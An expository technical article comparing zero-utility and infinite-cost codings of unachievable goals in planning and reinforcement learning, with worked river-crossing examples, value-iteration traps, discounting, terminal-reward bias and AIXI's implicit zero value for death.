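# Representing unachievable goals in expected-utility agents: zero utility or infinite cost

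## What it means to give an unachievable goal a number

An expected-utility agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Goals the agent can reach fit this model easily. A goal that is or may be unreachable is harder to represent, because calculating the average requires a utility for failure as well as for success, and the goal alone does not determine one. The two simplest options are zero utility (failure is worth nothing) and infinite cost (failure is worse than any amount of effort). Designers of planning and learning software use both, sometimes for the same kind of problem, and they can lead to different choices.

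### Goals, utilities and costs

In the planning literature, a goal is the set of outcomes in which the agent has achieved what it wanted. Wellman and Doyle (1991) pointed out in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that such a set gives a planner no reason to prefer one successful plan to another, and "no guidance whatever" when no plan succeeds.

A utility function assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x. If a plan leads to outcome x with probability p(x), its expected utility is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over all outcomes. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) starts with the simplest utility function for a goal, which is 1 if the goal holds when the plan ends and 0 if it does not. A plan that succeeds with probability p then has expected utility p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p, so the agent maximizes its chance of success. Haddawy and Hanks also showed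 that two-valued functions are the only ones for which the plan more likely to succeed is always better. If the agent also cares about fuel or time, the best plan may have a lower chance of success.

Cost is whatever the agent spends on the way to its goal, such as fuel or time, added up over its steps, and lower is better. When actions have uncertain results, the agent needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The natural measure of a policy is its expected total cost. A cost of zero means the agent spent nothing, whereas a utility of zero has no plain meaning until someone fixes the scale.

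### The free choice of zero and unit

The usual justification for averaging utilities is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sets out the theorem's four axioms. Three of them are completeness, transitivity and independence. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

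The remaining axiom, continuity, matters most for unachievable goals. If the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then under continuity there is some probability p, from 0 to 1, at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) uses a version for strict preferences. If L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse, where both lotteries have nonzero probability in each mixture. If N is failure, the agent must therefore accept some nonzero chance of it, however bad it is, for the chance to get L instead of M. An agent that treats failure as infinitely bad would accept no such chance. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) finds the same conflict when comparing infinite values,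 and resolving it requires either dropping the axiom or allowing infinitely small probabilities.

An agent's preferences meet the four axioms exactly when there is a real-valued utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so replacing u with a·u + b, where a is greater than zero, changes no preferences. Here a sets the unit and b sets the zero, much as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem, including this uniqueness.

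Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build a utility function step by step, which shows where the freedom to choose its scale comes from. They assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of each outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. Zero on this scale means the worst outcome considered. Any other two starting numbers would work, as long as the best outcome got the larger one.

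That freedom applies only to the utility function as a whole, though, not to individual outcomes. Suppose reaching a goal has utility 10, staying at home 2 and failing −5. A plan with a 0.3 chance of success has expected utility 0.3·10 + 0.7·(−5) = −0.5, so the agent stays at home. Adding 5 to all three utilities puts failure at zero, and the agent still stays at home because the plan's expected utility is 4.5 and staying at home has utility 7. But resetting only failure to zero changes the agent's preferences. The agent now chooses the plan, because its expected utility is 3 and staying at home still has utility 2.

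### Four kinds of unreachable or doubtful goal

For the purposes of choice, a goal is unachievable if no available course of action has a positive probability of reaching it from the agent's current state. Quite different situations fit this definition. A goal that is merely in doubt does not fit it, although it resembles the goals that do.

A goal can be contradictory, such as being across the river and also not across it. Since a goal is a set of outcomes, a contradictory goal is the empty set, and a utility function has no outcome to which it could assign the value of success. Wellman and Doyle formally define a proposition as a goal if every outcome in which it holds is at least as good as the matching outcome in which it does not, with all else equal. A contradiction and its negation both meet this definition trivially, because neither gives any pairs of outcomes to compare. Their stricter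 definition, which requires a strict preference in at least one pair, excludes both.

A physically impossible goal is different, because someone can describe the outcome and want it. Its probability is zero under every action, but its utility can still be meaningful. The difficulty is measuring that utility. Haddawy and Hanks consider a planner that must deliver a single object to a warehouse, where the hour of delivery matters. Their standard method scales the utilities against an outcome in which the delivery happens at every hour, which cannot occur. They warn that people may answer inaccurately when they have to weigh gambles over impossible outcomes, and suggest either assessing the utility function directly or choosing other reference outcomes.

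Haddawy and Hanks also keep impossibility out of the preferences. In one of their examples, someone wants a truck to be clean and at the depot by noon, but the only road is muddy and there is nowhere to wash the truck on arrival. There may be no plan that achieves both goals. Haddawy and Hanks treat this as a fact about probabilities, which leaves the preference for a clean truck unchanged. This seems right, because a designer who lowers the utility of a clean truck when the road is muddy counts the mud in both the probabilities and the utility, and has to remember to restore the utility when the road dries.

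The goal may also have been reachable earlier but no longer be. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) define a dead end as a state from which no policy has a positive probability of reaching the goal. Whether the agent is at a dead end therefore depends on its current state, and the same goal may be easy to reach from a neighboring one.

The fourth case is a goal that may or may not be achievable. The doubt can come from chance in the world (a strong current) or from the agent's ignorance (the bridge may be gone), and an expected-utility agent represents both as probabilities. In theory, there is a sharp distinction between a small chance and none. *SUN* (2026) presents a way for a learning agent to choose which goals to pursue. It proves that a goal scores exactly zero if it has zero probability under every policy in a given class, while a goal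 with a small positive probability keeps a positive, if lower, score. Because the result depends on the class of policies, a goal's score can rise above zero when the agent learns a new skill.

A finite value for failure affects an agent's choice mainly when success is uncertain. If failure is certain whatever the agent does, and its value is added to the value of everything else, the same number appears in the expected utility of every action and cancels out when the agent compares them. If some actions are more likely to succeed than others, the number gets more weight in the expected utility of those more likely to fail.

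### Three places for a number

Haddawy and Hanks build an agent's utility from separate terms, one for each goal and one for the resources that the agent uses up. For a single goal, and with costs that simply subtract, this comes to

expected utility = p·S + (1 − p)·F − C

where p is the chance of success, S the value of reaching the goal, F the value of failing and C the expected price of the attempt. A designer who wants to mark a goal as unachievable could change any of the three numbers.

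"Zero utility" is ambiguous. It can mean that failure is worth zero (F = 0) while success keeps its positive value S, or that the goal no longer counts at all, so that S and F are both zero. The two are easy to confuse because when the probability of success, p, is zero, the goal adds nothing to expected utility in either case. They differ when success is possible. If p is 0.2, an agent with S = 1 and F = 0 gains 0.2 by trying and will give up some utility elsewhere to do so, whereas an agent with both at zero will give up nothing, whatever the probability.

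Infinite cost is also ambiguous, since it can mean a penalty for failing (in F) or the total cost of an attempt that never ends (in C). The developers of PRISM, a program that checks models of probabilistic systems, had the second meaning in mind. When a user asks for the expected reward (often a time or other cost) that a system accumulates before it reaches a target, PRISM returns infinity if the probability of reaching the target is less than 1. The developers describe this as a design choice, made because a run that never reaches the target will often accumulate reward forever.

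Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, let the modeller count a run that misses its target as zero, as infinity or as whatever it accumulated. They consider infinity natural for minimizing the time an algorithm takes to finish. They prefer zero for maximizing a reward without favouring runs that never finish, and the accumulated total for measuring how much of a resource the system consumes. Two papers from August 2026 on closely related models also differ. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) gives paths that miss the target a reward of zero, while *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) contains an example where the expected reward is infinite because the system can end in a failed state.

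Chen and colleagues' reasons depend on whether higher numbers are better or worse. Zero is the worst possible score when the scale measures rewards that are never negative, but it is the best possible score on a scale of costs, where a failed run would be scored as if it had no cost.

### The crossing example

A small decision problem illustrates the differences. An agent wants to cross a river and has one chance to do so. It can take a careful route, take a quick one or stay where it is.

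| Option | Cost | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Quick | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent incurs the full cost of its route whether or not it gets across. If it fails on either route, or stays, it is in a dead end and can never reach the far bank. The goal is therefore uncertain before the agent chooses, with a best chance of 0.9, and unachievable after a failure.

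The table alone is not enough to choose between Careful and Quick. Careful costs nine units more and raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse failure is than success. Stay has the lowest cost but is certain to fail, and whether it can ever be the right choice also depends on the number assigned to failure.

### Zero and infinity as two codings of one fact

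Zero utility and infinite cost look like opposite extremes, but a simple formula connects them. Take a number g between 0 and 1 and turn every cost C into the utility

u = g^C.

Success at no cost has utility 1, and each unit of cost multiplies the utility by g. With g = 1/2, costs of 1, 3 and 10 become utilities of 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.001. As the cost grows without limit, the utility shrinks towards zero, and an infinite cost has a utility of exactly zero. Infinite cost and zero utility therefore both mean that the agent never reaches the goal.

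Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, applied this formula to planning problems with uncertain actions, building on work by Howard and Matheson from 1972. (They write costs as negative rewards, and their base γ is 1/g, which is greater than 1.) They also interpreted g^C as the probability that an attempt survives C units of cost, if each unit has a 1 − g chance of ending it for good. In one of their examples, a robot gripper tries to move a block, which costs one minute, works with probability 0.1 and drops the block on the table with probability 0.9. For g = 1/2, they halve both probabilities, to 0.05 and 0.45, and assign the missing 0.5 to an extra state that is worth nothing and has no exit. A planner that ignores cost and maximizes the chance of success in the altered problem will also maximize expected utility in the original one.

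The same formula is standard in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Chang and Bansal note in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) that the usual method gives a value of γ^k for first reaching the target at step k, where γ is a discount factor below 1. This is g^C with a cost of one per step. Setting γ to 1 gives plain reachability, in which target states have value 1, all other end states have value 0, and the time taken does not matter.

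*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways of writing such a task down. In the goal-reward form the agent receives +1 at the goal and 0 on the way, and in the action-penalty form it pays a charge for each step until it arrives. With discounting, the two express the same preferences. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) gives the value of being d steps from the goal, under a charge of 1 per step, as

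V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ).

The discounted value of the per-step charges is γ^d multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), minus 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, an agent that never arrives therefore has a value of −100, as long as the charges continue after failure. The same agent has a value of 0 in the goal-reward form, and minus infinity if the charges are not discounted. The change from 0 to −100 is harmless, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows utilities to be rescaled and shifted, but no rescaling or shift can turn a finite value into an infinite one.

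An agent that minimizes cost and an agent that maximizes g^C rank certain outcomes the same way, because a lower cost always means a higher g^C. Both put never arriving last. They can disagree about gambles, because averaging the costs and then applying the formula does not give the same answer as applying the formula and then averaging. For example, a cost-minimizer is indifferent between a sure cost of 3 and an even chance of costs 1 and 5, since both average 3. With g = 1/2, the sure cost has utility 0.125 and the gamble has (0.5 + 0.03125)/2, or about 0.27, so the agent that maximizes g^C prefers the gamble. The curve of g^C is steeper at low costs, so reducing the cost from 3 to 1 adds more utility than increasing it from 3 to 5 removes.

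The disagreement is larger when the unlucky result is failure. Koenig and Simmons compare a plan that is certain to reach the goal at a cost of 3 with one that has an even chance of reaching it at a cost of 1 or never reaching it. For g = 1/2, the sure plan has utility 0.125 and the risky plan has utility 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·0 = 0.25, so a utility-maximizer takes the risky plan. A cost-minimizer takes the sure plan, because a one-half chance of infinite cost makes the risky plan's expected cost infinite. Koenig and Simmons see nothing wrong with the risky choice under utility theory, since a robot in a race that only rewards first place might well accept some chance of not finishing.

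Both codings also discard the costs an agent incurs without reaching the goal, which the crossing example includes. An agent that fails on the careful route has incurred a cost of 10, one that fails on the quick route has incurred a cost of 1, and one that stays has incurred none. Coding failure as infinite cost assigns infinity to all three, and coding it as zero utility assigns zero to all three. The following sections show how each coding then ranks Careful, Quick and Stay.

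## Counting failure as zero utility

The simplest way to count failure as zero is to give success a utility of 1, so that expected utility equals the probability of success. In the crossing example, Careful scores 0.9, Quick 0.8 and Stay 0, so the agent would take the careful route whatever it cost.

### The case for success probability

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility, even one that usually fails or never finishes. The agent can therefore compare any two policies, which expected cost does not always allow. In an example from Chang and Bansal, the agent chooses once between an action that reaches the target with probability 1/2 and another that reaches it with probability 3/4. If the chosen action fails, the agent enters a state it cannot leave. The usual cost-based model is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which the agent must reach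 a goal at the least expected cost when actions have uncertain results. This model applies only if some policy is certain to reach the goal, and no policy in the example is. The agent can still maximize its probability of success by choosing the second action, which succeeds with probability 3/4.

Maximizing the chance of success also requires fewer estimates. In *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) consider an agent that plans the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The costs of the individual steps, such as inserting control rods or adjusting the coolant, are hard to estimate, and the penalty for a failed shutdown is especially hard. Kolobov and colleagues therefore set the step costs to zero and give the goal a reward of 1. Setting every cost to zero is still a value judgment, because it treats the steps as unimportant compared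 with the shutdown. That seems right for a reactor, but it is less plausible for someone who would merely like to cross a river.

Another advantage is that zero has a definite meaning. In their 2012 paper on dead ends, Kolobov and colleagues point out that solving for the highest achievable success probabilities also identifies the dead ends, which score exactly zero. The designer does not have to mark unachievable goals separately.

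The measure is common in practice. In one part of the 2008 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, the organizers ran each planner's policy 100 times per problem and ranked the planners by how often they reached the goal. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) applies the measure to network security, where a company may want to know whether an attacker could reach its customer data with a probability above 0.01. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring in language model training, where a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the model's accuracy.

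The drawback is that the agent ignores cost, even between policies that are equally likely to succeed. In another of Chang and Bansal's examples, one action reaches the target in a single step and another reaches it through a long chain of intermediate states. Both are certain to reach the target, so both have value 1. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) describes a person who can cross a river for certain by walking 10,000 meters to a bridge, or start swimming earlier at some risk of going over a waterfall. An agent that maximizes its chance of success always walks to the bridge, however small the risk of swimming from a point just short of it. Freire and Delgado think a sensible person would accept a slightly higher risk for a large enough reduction in cost.

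### The waiting trap

To find the highest achievable probability of success, a planner looks for values that satisfy

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

where V(s) is the value of state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next. V is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever a run has ended in failure. In other words, a state is worth the average value of the states that its best action leads to.

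The true success probabilities satisfy this equation, but other numbers may satisfy it too. Take a state with two actions. "Wait" leaves the agent where it is, and "go" reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. The equation becomes

V = max(V, 0.9)

and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. The correct answer is 0.9, because the agent can put off going for as long as it likes but cannot succeed without going.

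If an agent settles on a wrong solution such as V = 1, it values waiting at 1 and going at only 0.9, so it waits forever and its actual chance of success is zero. Even with the correct estimate, V = 0.9, waiting and going tie, so an agent that always breaks the tie in favor of waiting also never goes. Chang and Bansal note that where such loops exist, a policy that always picks an action with the highest true value may cycle forever.

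This happens because the equation relates a state's value only to the values one step later. If the agent could succeed with probability 0.9 by going tomorrow, waiting today does not lower its chance of success, and the same is true tomorrow. Any finite delay is therefore harmless to an agent that counts only success. Waiting forever means never succeeding, but no single step of the calculation distinguishes it from a finite delay.

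Dead ends can produce an even larger error. If waiting is the only action available, the equation is V = V, and any number from 0 to 1 solves it. A planner could therefore assign a value of 1 to a state from which it can't reach the goal.

Such a loop is called an end component, a set of states in which the agent can keep moving forever without leaving. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the general result that, when the agent maximizes, giving all the states of an end component any number above their true value produces another solution. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) contains a small model in which the starting state can take any value above 0.5. These loops are not rare. The reactor agent can insert and raise the control rods indefinitely, and three of the nine standard models on which Chang and Bansal tested their learning method contained end components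 that they had to remove first.

### How planners remove traps

One remedy is to start the estimates at zero. Planners usually solve the equation by value iteration, which starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the value of the right-hand side. In the example, a guess of 0 becomes max(0, 0.9) = 0.9 and stays there, whereas a guess of 1 stays at 1. The true probabilities are always the smallest solution, and Steinmetz and colleagues explain that estimates starting from zero converge to them.

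Starting from zero also has disadvantages. Estimates that rise from below do not show how far they still have to rise. If the planner also computes a second set from above, the true value lies between the two, and the planner can stop when they are close. High starting estimates also save work, because the planner can ignore an action that looks worse than an alternative even on optimistic assumptions. In the waiting example, though, the lower estimate would reach 0.9 and the upper one would stay at 1, so the two would never meet. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) deals with this by changing the model beforehand so that its largest and smallest solutions coincide.

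The change depends on whether the loop has an exit. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025), which also maximizes the chance of success, merges all end components with no exit into a single failure state and collapses each of the others into one state. Merging the states of a loop is safe because the agent can move between them with certainty and without penalty, so they all have the same chance of success. The merged state keeps only the actions that can lead out of it. In the example, "wait" disappears, "go" remains, and the equation becomes V = 0.9.

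Finding every loop in advance may require examining the whole model. In 2011, Kolobov and colleagues proposed FRET (find, revise, eliminate traps), a method that looks for loops as it runs. It starts from optimistic estimates and updates them until they satisfy the equation. It then follows only the actions that currently look best and searches for goal-free groups of states that these actions never leave. If some other action leads out of the group, every state in the group gets the value of the best such action. If none does, the group is a dead end, which is worth zero when the agent counts only success. The method repeats these steps until it finds no more traps. With an initial estimate of 1 in the waiting example, it would find that "wait" looks best but stays in the same state, identify "go" as the only exit, and lower the estimate to 0.9.

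The agent still needs a policy that takes the exit. FRET builds one backwards from the goal, at each step adding a state and a best action that has some chance of leading into the part already covered. "Wait" leads only back to the same state, so it can't qualify before "go" does. Steinmetz and colleagues later changed the search for traps to follow one chosen policy instead of every action that ties for best. On benchmark problems with loops, their version raised coverage, the share of problems solved, by 32%.

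The trap therefore comes mostly from the method of calculation. The utility function itself clearly favours going, which has an expected utility of 0.9, over waiting forever, which has an expected utility of 0. Chang and Bansal also prove that once the loops are removed, the equation has only one solution and their learning method converges to it. But even with the traps removed, an agent that counts only success has no reason to go today rather than next year.

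### Discounting success by cost

The usual cure is to score a success at g^C instead of 1, so that it is worth less the more it costs. Failure still has utility 0. If waiting and going each cost one unit, the equation for the waiting example becomes

V = max(g·V, g·0.9)

and its only solution is V = 0.9g. With g = 0.9, going now is worth 0.81 and waiting one step before going is worth 0.729, so the agent goes now. Waiting must have a cost for this to work. If it were free, its factor would be g^0 = 1 and the trap would be back.

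In the crossing example, the expected utility of a route is its success probability multiplied by g^C. Setting g = 1 gives plain success counting.

| Option | g = 1 | g = 0.99 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.814 | 0.314 |
| Quick | 0.8 | 0.792 | 0.72 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With g = 0.9, the agent switches to the quick route. Each unit of cost now matters as much as losing a tenth of the chance of success, and the careful route costs nine units more than the quick one. Even if the careful route were certain to succeed, it would score only 0.349. The two routes tie when g^9 = 8/9, or g ≈ 0.987. Above that value, the agent takes the careful route.

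Ayoub and colleagues analyze this change of preference for tasks with a limited number of steps. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful runs take L steps on average, its discounted value for g close to 1 is approximately

p·(1 − (1 − g)·(L − 1))

Their model doesn't count the first step, hence L − 1. When g is very close to 1, even a small difference in p outweighs the second factor, so length matters only between policies with the same p. They prove that a policy that stays optimal for every g sufficiently close to 1 has the highest chance of success, and the shortest successful runs among policies with that chance. If g is too low, the agent may prefer a shorter policy that succeeds less often.

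They also tested this on language models, whose written reasoning can be long and take a lot of compute. They discounted the reward for a correct answer according to the number of tokens (word fragments) the model used for reasoning, leaving the final answer and the formatting undiscounted. The models' responses to mathematics problems became much shorter, and their accuracy matched that of models trained without discounting. Because shorter responses give a model less text to learn from, the models trained with discounting got more attempts during training to keep the total amount of text comparable.

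How close g must be to 1 depends on the problem. If the careful route cost 100 instead of 10, the tie would move from 0.987 to about 0.9988, and a still higher cost would move it closer to 1. So no single g below 1 guarantees the highest chance of success in every problem. Freire and Delgado prove similar results for an agent that minimizes discounted costs. If two policies differ in their chance of success, a discount factor close enough to 1 favors the one more likely to succeed, provided the goal carries a reward. But for any fixed discount factor, there is a problem in which the agent prefers the policy less likely to succeed. Chang and Bansal cite a stronger 2022 result by Alur and colleagues, that no general translation of success probability into discounted rewards preserves the best policy. A designer who knows the problem can calculate a safe g, but an agent still learning the probabilities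 cannot.

### Discounting and risk

Steinmetz and colleagues also study planning with a fixed budget, where reaching the goal counts only if the agent stays within budget. With a budget of 5 in the crossing example, Careful would score 0 and Quick 0.8. Discounting has the same effect as a budget of unknown size. With g = 0.9, each unit of cost has a one-in-ten chance of exhausting the budget. This is another way to state Koenig and Simmons's reading of g^C as a chance of survival. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) likewise treats the discount factor as a random cut-off time.

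Such an agent likes gambles over cost, and not only when g is as low as 1/2. Suppose that success is certain and the agent can choose between a sure cost of 11 and an even chance of costs 1 and 21. Both average 11. With g = 0.9, the sure cost has utility 0.9^11, or about 0.314, and the gamble has utility

0.5·0.9^1 + 0.5·0.9^21 ≈ 0.505.

The agent strongly prefers the gamble and would exchange it only for a sure cost below about 6.5. Under the random-budget interpretation, a cost of 1 is within the budget nine times in ten. A cost of 11 exceeds the budget more often than not, so the agent has little more to lose from a cost of 21.

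Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, describe agents of this kind as "optimistic in the face of uncertainty." They consider robots that move among steep slopes or staircases, where arriving usually matters more than travel time. They show that a robot that discounts its rewards may choose a plan that can end in a trap even though another plan is certain to reach the goal. In the crossing example with g = 0.9, the agent would likewise take the quick route, with its one-in-five chance of never getting across, even if the careful route were certain to succeed.

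Whether this is a mistake depends on what the costs are. If each unit of effort carries a one-in-ten chance of ending the attempt, because the robot's battery may fail or the river is rising, then 0.314 is the true probability of success on the careful route and the agent is right to hurry. If the costs are sums of money that the agent can easily afford, spending them doesn't risk ending the attempt, and the agent's preference for gambles is only a by-product of the formula.

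The designer can reduce this taste by moving g closer to 1. At g = 0.99, the agent would accept a sure cost of about 10.5 in place of the gamble, close to the gamble's average of 11. But this also makes the agent care less about cost relative to success, and at g = 0.99 it takes the careful route again. Adjusting g alone therefore cannot make the agent both avoid the expensive route and be neutral about gambles over cost. Freire and Delgado use the same curve in their experiments, written as e^(−λC) with λ = 0.1, which makes g about 0.905. They add a separate bonus for reaching the goal, so g no longer has to determine how much success matters.

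### When failure is certain

Now suppose the river is in flood and neither route can succeed. Careful, Quick and Stay all have a success probability of zero, and so an expected utility of zero. Discounting does not change this, because zero multiplied by g^C is still zero. The tie-break in Ayoub and colleagues' result does not separate them either, because it compares the lengths of successful runs and there are none.

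The agent is therefore indifferent between its options under expected-utility theory, but it won't necessarily give up. If it breaks ties at random, it will set out on one of the two hopeless routes two times in three. If it takes the first action on its list, it may incur a cost of 10 every time without reaching the goal. Formal models often avoid the problem by ending the run when the agent fails. Chang and Bansal's model does this, so the agent has nothing left to decide, but a real robot on the near bank can still drain its battery.

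The indifference also ends as soon as one option has any chance of success. If the careful route had a one-in-a-million chance of success and the other options had none, it would have the highest expected utility, with or without discounting. A lower g can make the agent prefer a lower-cost route to a higher-cost one, but it cannot make it prefer Stay to a route that might succeed.

An agent that subtracts its costs behaves differently. If failure is again worth zero, its expected utility is p·S − C, where S is the value of success. When p is zero for every option, this reduces to −C, so the agent picks the lowest-cost option, however large S is. Careful scores −10, Quick −1 and Stay 0, so the agent stays where it is.

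## What the zero is measured against

Zero is the best score on the flooded river for the agent that subtracts its costs, but only because the alternatives are losses. An agent that values failure at zero may try to fail when every other outcome is a loss.

### Paying by the step

Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of utility for every minute until its attempt ends, and neither gains nor loses any afterward. Crossing takes ten minutes, while going over a nearby waterfall would end the attempt in one. Crossing then totals −10 and going over the waterfall totals −1, so the agent heads for the waterfall. A reward of more than 9 for getting across would reverse the choice.

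Adding 2 to every payment would also make the agent prefer crossing to the waterfall. It would then earn 1 per minute, so crossing would be worth 10 and the waterfall 1, though the agent would earn even more by never finishing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows a designer to add the same constant to the utility of every outcome without changing the agent's preferences. This change instead adds 20 to crossing and only 2 to the waterfall, because the attempts differ in length.

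This problem is common in reinforcement learning, where programs usually stop counting rewards when a run ends. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) disputes the standard view that a value of zero after the end carries "no information". Zero understates what the last state is worth compared with the others if all rewards are positive, and overstates it if all are negative.

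*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the run early. In one version every reward is +1, so it should keep going, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should stop. An algorithm that learns negative rewards for all states regardless of the task does badly in the first version and does well in the second only because its bias happens to suit the task.

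The bias can also prevent learning. In adversarial imitation learning, a second program estimates how closely the agent's behavior resembles an expert's, and the agent's reward depends on this estimate. One common formula takes the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, so the reward is always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments in which agents trained with this formula failed to learn a task that could end in several ways. Formulas that give only positive rewards create the opposite bias, so the agent puts off finishing. One fix is to learn a reward for the state after the task ends, instead of leaving it at zero.

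*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers agents that learn rewards from people's choices between short clips of behavior. Adding a constant to every reward does not change how well the rewards explain those choices, but it can change which policy is best. Deliberately setting the reward to zero after the task ends removes this ambiguity, but it assumes that people count the time afterwards as worth nothing. That may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other rewarding tasks.

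### How shortest-path theory prevents this

In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent incurs no further cost once it has reached the goal, so a cost of zero per step is meant to be reserved for agents that have succeeded. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, protect this meaning with two assumptions. Some policy must be certain to reach the goal from every state, and every policy that lacks this certainty must have infinite expected cost from at least one state. The waterfall violates both assumptions, because no policy leads out of it and an agent that goes over it incurs a cost of 1 and then no further cost.

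The assumption about infinite cost is needed even when the agent can always reach the goal. In Bertsekas and Yu (2013), *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, an agent can stay where it is at a cost of a per step, or go to the goal at a one-time cost of b. If a and b are both positive, staying forever has infinite cost, so the agent goes. If a is zero and b is still positive, staying forever costs nothing, so the cheapest policy is never to arrive. Designers can rule this out by giving every step some minimum positive cost, as *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) usually does. Bertsekas and Yu instead drop the infinite-cost assumption and look for the cheapest policy among those certain to arrive. Both remedies add a preference for arriving that the costs alone do not contain.

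Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also describe a case in which a constant shift is useful because it changes the agent's choice. In some stopping problems, the agent incurs a cost only when it stops. If its two ways of stopping cost 3 and 5, it never stops. Subtracting 6 from both makes them −3 and −1, and the agent now takes the first, because never stopping still costs zero. Their main theorems do not cover this problem, because they require never stopping to have infinite cost.

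### Missing probability as death

A model can also assign zero to failure without anyone having specified that value. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found such a zero in AIXI, a formal model of an ideal learning agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers roughly every environment that a computer program can describe and gives simpler ones more weight. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, with later rewards discounted. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is useful for proving theorems.

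Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI therefore has to allow for environments whose probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure. If an environment gives one percept probability 0.5 and another 0.3, and allows no others, 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

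They prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar model of death, in which the missing probability is assigned to a new state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Every policy keeps the same value, because a policy's value is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities and discount weights, and the new state adds only terms with a reward of zero. An agent with incomplete probabilities therefore behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although its design doesn't specify that number.

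The consequences depend on the sign of the other rewards. For an agent that already knows its true environment, Martin and colleagues prove two theorems:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some available action has a value other than zero.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

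Both follow from certain death having a value of exactly zero. Zero is the worst possible value on a reward scale from 0 to 1 and the best on a scale from −1 to 0.

The two scales would normally be interchangeable, since one is the other shifted by 1. To see what goes wrong, add a constant c to every reward. The value of a policy changes from V to

V + c·Σ γₜ·P(alive at step t)

where γₜ is the discount weight of step t and the sum runs over all steps. If the agent cannot die, the sum is the same for every policy and the ranking stays as it was. If it can, a policy with better survival odds has a larger sum, so a negative c lowers its value more. The theorem on utility functions still holds, because it concerns a shift of all outcomes and this shift leaves out death. A designer can restore the usual freedom by adding the death state explicitly and shifting its reward with the rest.

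Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that has to learn its environment. In a safe environment, AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying goes to zero, as it should. In a dangerous environment that a computer can simulate, the estimate for the actions the agent takes also goes to zero if the agent keeps surviving. Suppose an agent starts with equal belief in two worlds that are identical except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After surviving 10 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 0.26, and after 50 steps, about 0.005. The probability falls because the evidence that would favor the dangerous world is the agent's own death, which it cannot observe.

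AIXI need not conclude that it is immortal, however. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI may never jump and so never collect evidence against the danger. It gains false confidence only by taking risks and surviving them. The value assigned to death can then lose its influence even when the danger remains, because AIXI multiplies that value by an estimated probability of death that shrinks towards zero.

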